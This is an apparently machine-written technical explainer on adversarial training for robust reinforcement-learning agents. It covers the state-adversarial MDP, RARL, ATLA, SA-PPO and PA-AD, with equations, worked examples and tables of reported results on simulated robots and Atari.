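# Stochastic adversaries in the joint training of reinforcement-learning agents

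## Background: agents, perturbations and the game between two learners

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to act in an environment. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and, over many trials, shifts towards the behaviour that earns the most reward. Agents built on neural networks have learned to play video games and to walk in simulation, but small errors in what they observe can make them fail. One remedy is to train the agent together with a second learner, the adversary, whose reward rises when the agent's falls. The adversary falsifies the agent's observations or interferes with its actions, and the agent learns to do its task despite the interference. A deterministic adversary always interferes in the same way in the same situation, while a stochastic adversary draws its interference from a probability distribution. Which of the two teaches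 the agent more depends on game theory as well as engineering.

### States, actions and returns

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with a car that drives itself past a wall to a goal. The *state* $s$ is the car's true position, along with anything else that affects what happens next. An *action* $a$ is turning the wheel or braking. After each action, the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ and gives a reward $R(s,a,s')$, for example 1 for each step of progress and a large penalty for hitting the wall. When the next state depends only on the current state and action, the setup is a *Markov decision process* (MDP).

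The agent's *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards it collects, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 100. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on. The survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, gives the usual recursive form, the Bellman equation:

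$$V_{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_{\pi}(s')\big]$$

The related action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. Many training algorithms use a second network, the *critic*, to estimate $V$ or $Q$ while the policy learns.

### Where an adversary can act

Now suppose the car reads its position from GPS and the reading is two metres off. The policy picks the turn that would be right two metres away, and the car may hit the wall, although the road and the car's true position haven't changed. The error in the reading is an *observation perturbation*, and an adversary chooses that error instead of leaving it to chance.

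An adversary can also corrupt the action instead of the reading, so that the policy outputs a turn of ten degrees but the wheels turn only six. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) studies this kind of adversary. An adversary can also change the physical environment, for example through ice on the road, a gust from the side or a heavier load. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, formulate a separate optimisation problem for each of these, and group reward tampering with changes to the environment.

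Whether an adversary disturbs the environment or falsifies the agent's observations matters in practice. A self-driving car on ice can still have an accurate reading of its position, but if its GPS reading is false, better steering alone will not help. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the difference. When the adversary is fixed and acts on the environment, the agent still faces an ordinary MDP. When a fixed adversary falsifies observations, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, a harder class of problem in which the best policy typically needs memory of earlier steps.

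### The state-adversarial MDP

The standard model of falsified observations is the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, or SA-MDP, from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues. It adds an adversary $\nu$ and a *perturbation set* $B(s)$ to an MDP. The adversary maps the true state $s$ to a substitute $\nu(s)$, which the agent observes instead. $B(s)$ contains the substitutes allowed for $s$. Some limit is necessary, because an adversary free to show anything could make the problem trivial. In the paper's experiments, $B(s)$ contains every observation whose readings each differ from the true values by at most a budget $\epsilon$. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose state consists of 11 numbers, $\epsilon$ was 0.075 after the readings were normalised.

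For a fixed policy and a fixed adversary, the value of a state becomes

$$\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid \nu(s))\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s')\big]$$

This equation differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in the policy's input, which is the false observation $\nu(s)$ instead of the true state $s$. The transition probability $p$ and the reward $R$ still depend on $s$. A stochastic adversary shows $\hat s$ with probability $\nu(\hat s\mid s)$, so the right-hand side also averages over $\hat s$.

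The agent's *clean return* is what it earns when $\nu(s)=s$ for every state $s$. Its *worst-case return* is what it earns under the most damaging adversary that $B$ allows. Its return under ordinary sensor noise falls between the two. A partially observable MDP can describe such noise because it fixes the probability of each observation in each state, but these probabilities aren't fixed for an adversary that selects the worst error for this particular agent.

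A false observation does harm only by changing what the agent does, so it helps to measure that change, the *policy perturbation*. Two quantities recur. *Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is: a policy that turns left or right with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, one that turns left 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and one that always turns left has none. *KL divergence* measures how far one distribution lies from another: if the true position would make the car turn left with probability 0.9 and the false one makes it 0.5, the divergence of the first policy from the second is 0.53 bits. (It is not symmetric. The other way round it comes to 0.74.)

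Zhang and colleagues prove that the return an adversary can take from an agent is at most a constant times the largest policy perturbation it can cause. They measure that perturbation by total variation distance, which is 0.4 in the example just given and which KL divergence bounds from above. The constant is

$$\alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

This guarantee is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800, while the agent can lose at most 100, so the bound is informative only when no allowed observation shifts the policy by more than about half a percentage point. It gives a reason to keep policy perturbations small during training, but it does not forecast the damage.

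### A zero-sum game, and who commits first

The agent's aim is now to find the policy whose return is highest once the adversary has done its worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big],\qquad \nu(s)\in B(s)$$

This is a *zero-sum game*: when the agent receives a reward $r_t$, the adversary receives $-r_t$. The setup is convenient because researchers do not have to design a separate reward for the adversary, and any algorithm that trains an agent can train an adversary with the sign of the reward flipped. The game need not be zero-sum, however. *Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, gives the adversary a separate reward for safety failures, on the grounds that adversaries trained on the pure zero-sum game can end up too weak.

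The order of max and min matters. Suppose the car must take one of two roads, the adversary can block one of them, and the car scores 1 if it gets through and 0 otherwise. A player *commits first* when it fixes its strategy and the other player replies knowing that strategy. If the car commits first to a road, the adversary blocks that road and the car scores 0. If the adversary commits first, the car takes the open road and scores 1.

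Randomising removes the advantage of committing second. If the car chooses its road by a coin toss, and the adversary knows the odds but not the outcome, the car gets through half the time whichever road the adversary blocks. If the adversary also tosses a coin, the car can't do better than half by choosing a particular road. A strategy that randomises over choices is a *mixed strategy*, and a pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing only their own. The two coin tosses form a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, and the car's chance of getting through is one half whoever commits first.

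The order matters just as much when the adversary falsifies observations, as a small game in the appendix of Zhang and colleagues shows. Three states lie in a ring, and the agent can stay or move on. Moving gives a reward of 1 in the first state, staying gives a reward of 1 in the other two, and the adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one. With no adversary, the best policy moves out of the first state and then stays put, for a return of 100. An adversary that knows this policy shows the second state when the agent is in the first, and the first state when the agent is in either of the others. The agent then chooses the wrong action every time, for a return of 0. A policy that chooses by a fair coin toss in every state has a return of 50, because its actions don't depend on what it observes.

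If the order were reversed and the adversary had to fix that same substitution first, the agent could decode it by moving when it sees the second state and staying when it sees the first, and it would earn 100 again. In the SA-MDP, the minimum is inside the maximum, so the agent commits first and the adversary knows the policy it attacks. An adversary gains nothing by randomising against an agent that has already committed, so the case for stochastic adversaries must rest on their effect while both are still learning.

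Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier proofs that the max-min and the min-max are equal in games where both players see the true state, so it does not matter who commits first. This equality does not automatically carry over to an SA-MDP, where the agent sees only what the adversary shows it. Even when an equilibrium exists, it may be hard to reach. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) points out that when both players use neural networks, the optimisation is neither convex for one player nor concave for the other, and the solution can be prohibitively hard to find.

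### From attacks on trained agents to joint training

The first work in this area attacked agents without trying to improve them. In 2017 several groups froze trained agents and looked for small changes to the input that made them fail. Huang and colleagues attacked Atari-playing agents with the *fast gradient sign method*, a technique from image recognition that computes how the network's output responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel one small step in the harmful direction. Kos and Song used the agent's own value function to guide the search. Lin and colleagues attacked only at selected moments, and also planned sequences of false frames to lure the agent into a state of their choosing. Very small perturbations are enough. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a multi-step version of the gradient attack changed no pixel by more than 1/255 of its range, yet it cut an ordinary agent's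 score at Pong from +21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

In the same year, Pinto and colleagues introduced RARL, a method that trains an agent against an adversary. They were more concerned with simulators than with attackers, because a robot that learns to walk in simulation meets different friction and a different mass outside it. It is impractical to list every such difference, but many of them act on the robot like an extra force. More friction than expected, for instance, resembles a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. So they trained a second network to apply forces to the simulated body and gave it the negative of the robot's reward. These forces were two-dimensional pushes on the foot of Hopper or on the torso and both feet of a running "half-cheetah". The agent, which they call the "protagonist", learns for a while against a frozen adversary, then the adversary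 learns against a frozen agent, and the cycle repeats.

The adversary is trained to find the disturbances that topple the robot, because random pushes seldom find them. It also keeps changing, because the agent could overfit to the habits of a fixed adversary. Pinto and colleagues prefer an adversary that can do things the agent cannot, such as changing the friction of the ground. They compare giving both players the same powers to having a driving student and an instructor fight over a dual-control car. The main setting is the limit on the adversary's force. At zero, the method is ordinary training. If the limit is too high, learning becomes unstable, and in the extreme the agent can never complete the task and has nothing to learn from.

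The RARL experiments covered five tasks, with 50 policies trained per task from different random starts. On four of the tasks, the RARL agents earned a higher average reward than agents trained with the same algorithm but no adversary, even in tests with no disturbance. On the fifth, balancing a pole on a cart, both did equally well. These results are encouraging, though every test took place in a simulator. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from the same zero-sum game.

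RARL's adversary applies forces to the agent's body but does not alter its sensor readings. Early attempts to defend against falsified observations borrowed a method from image recognition, in which one attacks the classifier during training and adds the altered images to the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that this method, called *naive adversarial training*, worked badly. They trained simulated robots with PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, and used the critic's gradients to compute new false observations throughout training. The table gives average returns for ordinary agents and for agents attacked during half of their training steps.

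| Robot | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: random noise | Ordinary: critic attack | Ordinary: strongest attack | Naive adversarial training: clean | Naive adversarial training: strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3168 | 2915 | 1799 | 734 | 174 | 42 |
| Walker2d | 4620 | 4480 | 4589 | 914 | −11 | −12 |
| Humanoid | 5271 | 5648 | 5495 | 884 | 234 | 98 |

The agents did not become robust and also lost the ability to do the task. With every step under attack, Hopper's clean return fell to 6.

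The critic-attack column partly explains this. On Walker2d that attack did less harm than random noise, and on Humanoid the agent scored slightly higher under it than with no attack, so the training data contained little worth defending against. PPO's critic estimates only the value of states, so the attack searched for the observation with the lowest estimated value. For example, a false reading might put the car right beside the wall, but steering away in response may be harmless at the car's real position. The attack should have searched for the observation that triggers the worst action in the true state. Even with an action-value critic, such an attack is limited by the accuracy of the critic's estimates.

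A weak attack explains the lack of robustness better than the collapse in clean return, since a robot trained under perturbations that barely hurt it should still be able to walk. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to unstable training, and cite Behzadan and Munir's work on Atari games, in which agents struggled to adapt to attacks during training. The analogy with images was also weak. An altered picture of a cat keeps its label, so the classifier can still learn from the right answer, whereas an agent has no labels and learns only from the rewards that its own misled actions bring. The results also depend somewhat on the algorithm. With DDPG, which does learn action values, attacks on half the training steps cut Hopper's return under the strongest attack from 606 to 41 but left Walker2d's about the same, at 837 compared with 790.

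Zhang and colleagues (2021) blamed the weakness of these critic-based attacks and replaced them with an adversary that, like RARL's, learns from reward alongside the agent. They call this scheme ATLA.

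## The joint training loop

ATLA stands for "alternating training with learned adversaries". As in RARL, the agent and the adversary take turns to learn, each with its own policy network and critic. While one learns, the other stays fixed but keeps playing. In plain pseudocode:

```
start with an untrained agent π and an untrained adversary ν
repeat until the step budget runs out:

    # the agent stays fixed, the adversary learns
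    play a batch of steps; at each step:
        ν reads the true state s and draws a perturbation Δ
        ŝ = s + Δ, clipped so that it lies in B(s)
        π reads ŝ and draws an action a
        the environment gives a reward r and moves to s'
        store (s, Δ, −r, s')
    update ν so that the stored −r add up to more

    # the adversary stays fixed, the agent learns
    play a new batch in the same way, but
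        store (ŝ, a, r, ŝ')
    update π so that the stored r add up to more
```

Zhang and colleagues put the two halves of the loop in the opposite order, which matters only in the first round. Their algorithm also allows several updates in a row for either player, but they always used one each and did not tune the number.

The adversary's record contains the true state, because the adversary sees it, while the agent's record contains only the false observation. A simulator could easily supply the true state to the agent's critic during training, but the agents did worse when Zhang and colleagues trained on the true state instead of the false observation.

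Both updates use PPO. The learner draws its actions at random from its policy, compares how each one turned out with the critic's estimate, and makes the better ones more likely. For the agent, PPO maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid \hat s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid \hat s_t)}$$

The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better action $a_t$ turned out than the critic expected, and $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. With the common setting $c=0.2$, the objective stops rising once a good action has become 20% more likely, which keeps each update small. The adversary maximises the same expression with $\nu$ in place of $\pi$, $\Delta$ in place of $a$ and the true state in place of $\hat s$.

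ATLA's released settings for the smaller robots give the agent 2,441 short turns of 2,048 steps each, according to *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of re-implemented robust-training methods. The adversary therefore makes only one small improvement before the agent changes, and never has time to find the best attack on the current agent.

### The adversary's half

From the adversary's side, a frozen agent is a fixed mechanism that turns observations into action probabilities, much as gravity is a fixed mechanism that makes things fall. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that the agent and the environment then merge into one ordinary MDP. Its states are the true states $s$, and its actions are the false observations $\hat s$ that the adversary can show. Its transition probabilities are

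$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid \hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

and its reward, for any $\hat s$ in $B(s)$, is

$$\hat R(s,\hat s,s')=-\,\frac{\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid \hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s')}{\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid \hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)}$$

For any $\hat s$ outside $B(s)$ the reward is a large negative constant, so the best adversary never chooses one. The adversary picks the observation, not the action, so several actions could have led to $s'$. The fraction averages their rewards, weighting each action by how likely it was to have produced $s'$.

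Suppose a car is trying to reach the next junction and is rewarded only if it arrives. If it accelerates, it arrives in this step with probability 0.8 and receives a reward of 1. If it brakes, it arrives with probability 0.2 and receives 0.5. Shown its true position, the car accelerates with probability 0.9, so it arrives with probability $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$, and the adversary's reward on arrival is $-0.73/0.74\approx-0.99$. Shown a false position that makes it accelerate only half the time, the car arrives with probability 0.5, and the adversary's reward on arrival is $-0.9$. The adversary's expected reward for this step is therefore $-0.73$ if it shows the true position and $-0.45$ if it shows the false one. The adversary also counts later rewards, so it may choose a false position that reduces the car's reward less now but brings the car to a place where the next false reading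 does more damage. An attack chosen only to change the immediate action as much as possible ignores these later effects.

Because the merged problem is an MDP, a worst adversary against a frozen agent exists, and it need not randomise. When the states are few enough to list, one can compute it exactly by repeating the following update in every state until the values settle:

$$\tilde V(s)\leftarrow\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

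Because a robot's sensor readings are continuous, ATLA approximates the optimal adversary with a neural network trained by PPO. It clips forbidden observations to the edge of the perturbation set instead of penalizing them. The adversary needs only to play against the agent, without access to the agent's network or gradients.

Zhang and colleagues first tried this construction only to attack finished agents. The strongest earlier attack, "robust Sarsa", trains a separate action-value function for the frozen agent and searches for the observation that leads the agent to the lowest-valued action. It stopped the robots, cutting the return of an ordinary HalfCheetah agent from 7117 to 489 and that of an ordinary Ant, a four-legged robot, from 5687 to 268. The learned adversary made them run backwards, with returns of −660 and −872.

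### The agent's half

When the adversary stays fixed and the agent learns, the agent faces a partially observable MDP in which it observes $\hat s$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(\hat s\mid s)$. The false observations are like readings from a very bad sensor, but they follow a pattern that an agent with memory can exploit.

Zhang and colleagues show this in a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, and each visit to a trap gives −1. The adversary can replace the position the agent observes with any of the four adjacent cells. The agent's policy is a table, not a neural network. Without an adversary, the agent walks to the target. Against the optimal adversary, it walks into a trap repeatedly, and Zhang and colleagues give its total reward as minus infinity. That total is undiscounted; with their discount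 factor of 0.9, it could not fall below −10. This agent fails because of its policy, and a smoother or better-trained network would not help.

They then kept the adversary fixed and ran SARSOP, an approximate solver for partially observable problems. It produced a controller with eight internal memory states, which earned close to the full reward. A controller with memory can check a reading against its previous position and the direction it moved, and rule out some of the positions the reading suggests. But the controller beat only the adversary it was built for. Zhang and colleagues do not report what an adversary retrained against this controller would do, although the training loop does retrain the adversary.

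Solvers of this kind cannot handle problems the size of a simulated robot, so ATLA's stronger agents use an LSTM, a neural network that carries a running summary of its earlier inputs. It is trained on stretches of up to 100 steps. The policy $\pi(a_t\mid\hat s_t)$ becomes $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history of false observations and actions so far. The merged MDP assumes an agent that reacts only to the current observation. If the agent has memory, its action also depends on earlier observations, so the true state no longer contains all the information the adversary needs. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the adversary an LSTM when they tested LSTM agents.

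Each half of the loop is a recognised kind of learning problem, but the combination comes with no guarantee. In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues proved that an SA-MDP need not have a memoryless policy that is best in every state, because protecting one state can mean giving up value in another. The construction also does nothing to prevent the two players from repeatedly adapting to each other without settling on stable policies.

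### Exploration and rewarded randomness

In ATLA's pseudocode, the adversary samples its perturbation, so it is stochastic during training. This randomness is *exploration noise*, so ATLA does not test stochastic adversaries. Training with PPO can only reveal whether a different perturbation works better by trying it, so the network outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve, from which the perturbation is sampled. If one perturbation is clearly the most harmful, shrinking the spread around it improves the plain objective.

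An *entropy bonus* instead rewards the adversary for being unpredictable. It adds $\tau\,H(\nu(\cdot\mid s))$ to the adversary's objective, where $H$ is the entropy and the temperature $\tau$ sets its weight. Suppose that shifting the car's reading to the left does 1.00 units of harm to the agent and shifting it to the right does 0.99. At a temperature of zero, the best adversary always shifts left. At a positive temperature, the best probabilities are proportional to $e^{\text{harm}/\tau}$, so the adversary shifts left 97% of the time at $\tau=0.003$ and only 52% at $\tau=0.1$. If the right-hand shift did just 0.90 units of harm, an adversary with $\tau=0.003$ would practically never use it.

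ATLA includes a small entropy bonus for the adversary. The appendix lists twelve settings, for three versions of the method on four robots. The adversary's entropy weight is zero in three settings and at most 0.003 in the other nine. Zhang and colleagues picked these values in a small search, along with the learning rates, and did not study what the randomness contributed. For the agent, they explain that it sometimes needed a larger bonus, up to 0.01, to explore enough, because learning is harder with an adversary present. The practical effect of 0.003 depends on how the code scales rewards, but the adversary's bonus looks like an aid to exploration rather than an attempt to train the agent against a varied opponent.

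Clipping also changes the distribution of perturbations that the agent meets. If the adversary's bell curve is much wider than the perturbation set, most draws land outside the set and clipping moves them to its edge. Most readings are then off by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, with the sign varying at random. A later implementation in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) offers an alternative that squeezes the output smoothly into the allowed range and corrects the probabilities to match.

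### The 2021 results

Zhang and colleagues tested ATLA on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The observations of Walker2d and HalfCheetah have 17 numbers, against Hopper's 11, and Ant's has 111. Hopper kept its budget $\epsilon$ of 0.075, while Walker2d had 0.05 and the other two 0.15. They compared ATLA with ordinary PPO, with training on critic-based attacks, and with SA-PPO, their own method from 2020. SA-PPO uses no second learner. It adds a penalty to PPO's objective:

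$$\kappa\,\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

The penalty grows with the largest change in the policy's output that any allowed observation can cause, and $\kappa$ sets its weight. For a Gaussian policy with fixed standard deviation, the divergence is half the squared shift in the mean, measured in standard deviations. One version of ATLA also includes this penalty.

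Each cell of the table gives the clean return, followed by the return under the strongest attack.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 7117 / −660 | 5687 / −872 |
| PPO with critic attacks | 2755 / 291 | 4058 / 733 | 5241 / 447 | 3469 / −672 |
| SA-PPO (penalty only) | 3705 / 1076 | 4487 / 2908 | 3632 / 3028 | 4292 / 2511 |
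| ATLA | 2559 / 976 | 3138 / 2213 | 5417 / 2170 | 4894 / 33 |
| PPO, LSTM | 3060 / 784 | 2785 / 1259 | 5609 / −886 | 5696 / −513 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5766 / 2485 | 5612 / 716 |
| ATLA, LSTM and penalty | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 6157 / 4806 | 5359 / 3765 |

The testing was careful for its time. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each entry and reported the one with median robustness. They attacked it in six ways, including 30 versions of robust Sarsa and 100 to 200 separately trained adversaries, and kept the lowest average return.

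A learned adversary clearly beats a critic-based one as a training partner. Critic-based training did not wreck the clean return this time, as it had in 2020, but it still left the agents fragile. Zhang and colleagues write that plain ATLA outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but their own results put it behind SA-PPO on all four robots. ATLA overtakes SA-PPO only when it uses an LSTM, and then only on Hopper and Walker2d.

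Without an adversary in training, the LSTM's memory made little difference, changing the return under attack by a few hundred points at most and lowering it on HalfCheetah. Adding the LSTM to ATLA raised that return by about 250 points on Hopper, 320 on HalfCheetah, 680 on Ant and 1,000 on Walker2d. This fits the theory, since an agent that never encounters false observations in training has no reason to learn to discount them.

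The penalty added about 550 points on Hopper, 2,300 on HalfCheetah and 3,000 on Ant, but only 20 on Walker2d. At least on Hopper, a stronger penalty did not make up for the lack of an adversary. Zhang and colleagues raised $\kappa$ in SA-PPO as far as 1 without matching ATLA's robustness, and at that value the clean return had fallen to 1436. They did not train an LSTM agent with the penalty and no adversary, so the table does not show how much of the last row's lead over SA-PPO comes from the adversary and how much from memory.

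Some entries also vary considerably from episode to episode, such as the 1772 for Hopper, which has a standard deviation of 802. Performance did not improve steadily during training either. Under robust Sarsa attacks, the same kind of Hopper agent scored 3181 when training was 80% complete and 2244 at the end.

### Later tests

In 2026, Andam and colleagues retrained ATLA without an LSTM or the penalty and attacked each agent with 2,328 learned adversaries. They used this many because the attacker settings that hurt one kind of agent most seldom hurt another kind most, so an agent can look robust by luck against a small set of attackers. The table compares the two studies' returns under the strongest attack.

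| Robot | ATLA, 2021 | ATLA, 2026 | Penalty only, 2021 | Penalty only, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 976 | 869 | 1076 | 1129 |
| Walker2d | 2213 | 222 | 2908 | 401 |
| HalfCheetah | 2170 | 343 | 3028 | 3796 |

On Walker2d both methods nearly collapsed, which suggests that the harder tests, or the newer version of the simulated robot, were a large part of the cause. On HalfCheetah only ATLA did. One likely reason is training time: Andam and colleagues gave every method 2 million steps, while Zhang and colleagues had given ATLA 5 million and the penalty method 2 million. This can't be confirmed from the data, because the implementations also differ and the 2026 study had only three agents per method. The study also promotes a rival method. It reports no attacked return for an ordinary PPO agent, so it does not show how much protection ATLA still gave. It does show that the plain loop,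 given the same number of agent steps as the other methods, can leave an agent with less than a tenth of its clean return when under attack.

The version with an LSTM and the penalty has held up better, though in easier tests. Chen and colleagues compared it with other methods on Hopper under 22 kinds of disturbance. Among the methods that learn by interacting with the environment, it came first against both false observations and corrupted actions, although it had trained only on false observations. The attacks on observations were random noise and a gradient attack with a budget of at most 0.05, less than the 0.075 used in training, and none came from a learned adversary. The agent kept less than half of its normal score when Chen and colleagues changed friction, masses, motor strength and reaction delay together and added pushes.

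### What the loop costs

Joint training requires more experience than ordinary training. ATLA's agents trained for 5 million steps on the three smaller robots, against 2 million for ordinary PPO. On Ant both had 10 million. Zhang and colleagues say that longer training does not help ordinary agents under strong attack, so the unequal budgets may not have distorted that comparison much. The adversary's training steps are additional to the agent's, and they double the total if both use equal batches. In tests by Andam and colleagues, where each player had 2 million steps, ATLA took 2.1 times as long to train on HalfCheetah as PPO did. Training with the penalty alone took 1.9 times as long, since finding the worst observation for every training state also takes a lot of computation, but it needed no additional steps in the environment. Additional steps matter more on a real robot than in a simulator.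 PPO also discards each batch after using it, whereas off-policy methods store old experience and reuse it. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) compares off-policy agents trained for 0.5 to 1.5 million steps with PPO-based ones trained for 5 million.

The second drawback is the extra tuning. Four networks now need learning rates, and each player has its own entropy weight. In the 2021 settings, the learning rate of the adversary's policy ranged from a fifth of the agent's to ten times the agent's, depending on the robot and the version, so there is no rule of thumb to take from them. In Chen and colleagues' settings for HalfCheetah, it was 30 times the agent's. Andam and colleagues had to add a schedule, absent from the original, that gradually raises the perturbation budget while the agent learns, and they call it important for convergence.

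Large observations make both problems worse. ATLA's adversary has to choose a value for every number the agent observes, and Andam and colleagues say this is why it learns slowly when observations are large. Plain ATLA did worst on Ant, where the agent observes 111 numbers, with a return of 33 under attack. Even on Walker2d, the adversary must choose 17 numbers at every step to disturb a policy that outputs only six.

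## Choosing a change of policy and crafting the observation that causes it

On Walker2d, ATLA's adversary has to choose only 17 numbers at each step. An Atari agent typically receives four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and has at most 18 actions. An adversary like ATLA's would have to choose a shift for every pixel at every step and learn from only the agent's reward.

The adversary's first shifts are random, and random shifts barely affect an agent that reads 28,224 pixel values. Suppose every pixel influences the agent's preference for one action over another equally strongly, with some raising it and others lowering it. If the adversary shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, all 28,224 effects add up. If it picks each direction at random, most effects cancel, and the total is typically $\sqrt{28{,}224}=168$ times smaller. Random attempts therefore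 all earn the adversary about the same reward, which gives it little to learn from.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, ran into this problem when they trained ATLA's adversary against Atari agents. On Pong it cut the score only from 21 to 20. Their alternative, PA-AD ("policy adversarial actor director"), splits the adversary in two. A *director* learns which change in the agent's action probabilities does the most harm, and a *generator* finds an allowed observation that produces this change. PA-AD's generator does not learn; it solves an optimisation problem at each step. (Sun and colleagues call it the "actor", a word that usually means the policy in reinforcement learning.)

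The split works because a false observation does harm only by changing the policy, and the harm from a given change depends on the environment alone. The director therefore needs trial and error only to learn about the environment. The generator learns how observations affect the policy from the network's gradients, which give the effect of every pixel at once. This requires access to the agent's weights, which ATLA's adversary does not need, but joint training provides that access because the same program trains both learners.

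### What a generator can deliver

An example agent reads two numbers, $x$ and $y$. It moves right with probability $\sigma(2x-y)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and left otherwise. At $x=0.3$ and $y=0.2$, $2x-y$ is 0.4, so the agent moves right with probability 0.599.

Suppose the adversary can shift each reading by at most 0.1 and is trying to make the agent move left. The probability of moving left has a gradient of −0.480 with respect to $x$ and 0.240 with respect to $y$, so the generator lowers $x$ and raises $y$. The false reading $(0.2,\,0.3)$ reduces $2x-y$ to 0.1 and the probability of moving right to 0.525. The opposite shift raises that probability to 0.668, and all other allowed readings give values in between.

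A director can therefore request a larger change in policy than the generator can produce. Making both moves equally likely requires lowering $2x-y$ by 0.4. A shift of $\delta$ in both readings lowers it by $3\delta$, so $\delta$ would have to be 0.133. If the director requests a probability of 0.5, 0.4 or 0.1, the generator's best option is the same reading, $(0.2,\,0.3)$. A director can randomise over such requests without varying what the agent sees, which matters for later methods such as ATSA that reward the director for entropy.

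The same shift has no effect if the agent always takes its more probable action instead of drawing at random, because it still moves right when that action has a probability of 0.525. A budget of 0.1 therefore does not change this agent's move, but 0.14 is enough to reverse it.

### How PA-AD divides the work

PA-AD's director specifies only a direction, and the generator pushes the policy as far in that direction as the perturbation set allows. With $n$ actions, the director outputs a vector $d$ of $n$ numbers between −1 and 1 that add up to zero, since one probability can rise only if another falls. For a car that can turn left, go straight or turn right, $d=(0.5,\,-0.5,\,0)$ moves probability from going straight to turning left. Writing $\Delta\pi=\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)-\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ for the policy perturbation, the generator solves

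$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \|\Delta\pi\|\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \Delta\pi^{\top}d=\|\Delta\pi\|\,\|d\|$$

The constraint holds only when $\Delta\pi$ points exactly along $d$.

If the agent always takes its most probable action, the director instead picks a target action, and the generator maximises the gap between that action's probability and the highest probability among the other actions. For robots, whose actions are continuous, the director picks a target such as a set of joint torques, and the generator looks for the observation that brings the agent's action closest to it.

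The director learns the same way as ATLA's adversary, with the generator as part of its environment. Its reward depends on what the agent actually does, so if the generator can't fully cause the policy change the director requests, the director is rewarded only for the effect of the partial change.

Like ATLA's adversary, the director has to look beyond the immediate step. Sun and colleagues prove this with small decision problems like this one. A car can take a side road for a guaranteed reward of 0.6, or drive on to a second junction, where its reward normally averages 0.9. It drives on with probability 0.6. The adversary can shift this probability by 0.1 either way, and at the second junction it can cut the average reward to 0.2. A short-sighted adversary makes driving on less likely, because driving on is normally better, and the car's average reward is $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.6=0.40$.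 An adversary that plans ahead makes driving on more likely, which reduces the average reward to $0.7\times0.2+0.3\times0.6=0.32$.

### The optimality claim

Sun and colleagues prove that some worst adversary always pushes the policy as far as possible. If the policy is fixed in every state but one, and the agent's action probabilities in that state are gradually mixed with a perturbed version, the agent's value moves in only one direction or stays constant. So if going part of the way is harmful, going all the way is at least as harmful. The director can therefore ignore distance and still find a worst attack. This rule does not hold for the observations themselves, where a larger shift may do less harm than a smaller one.

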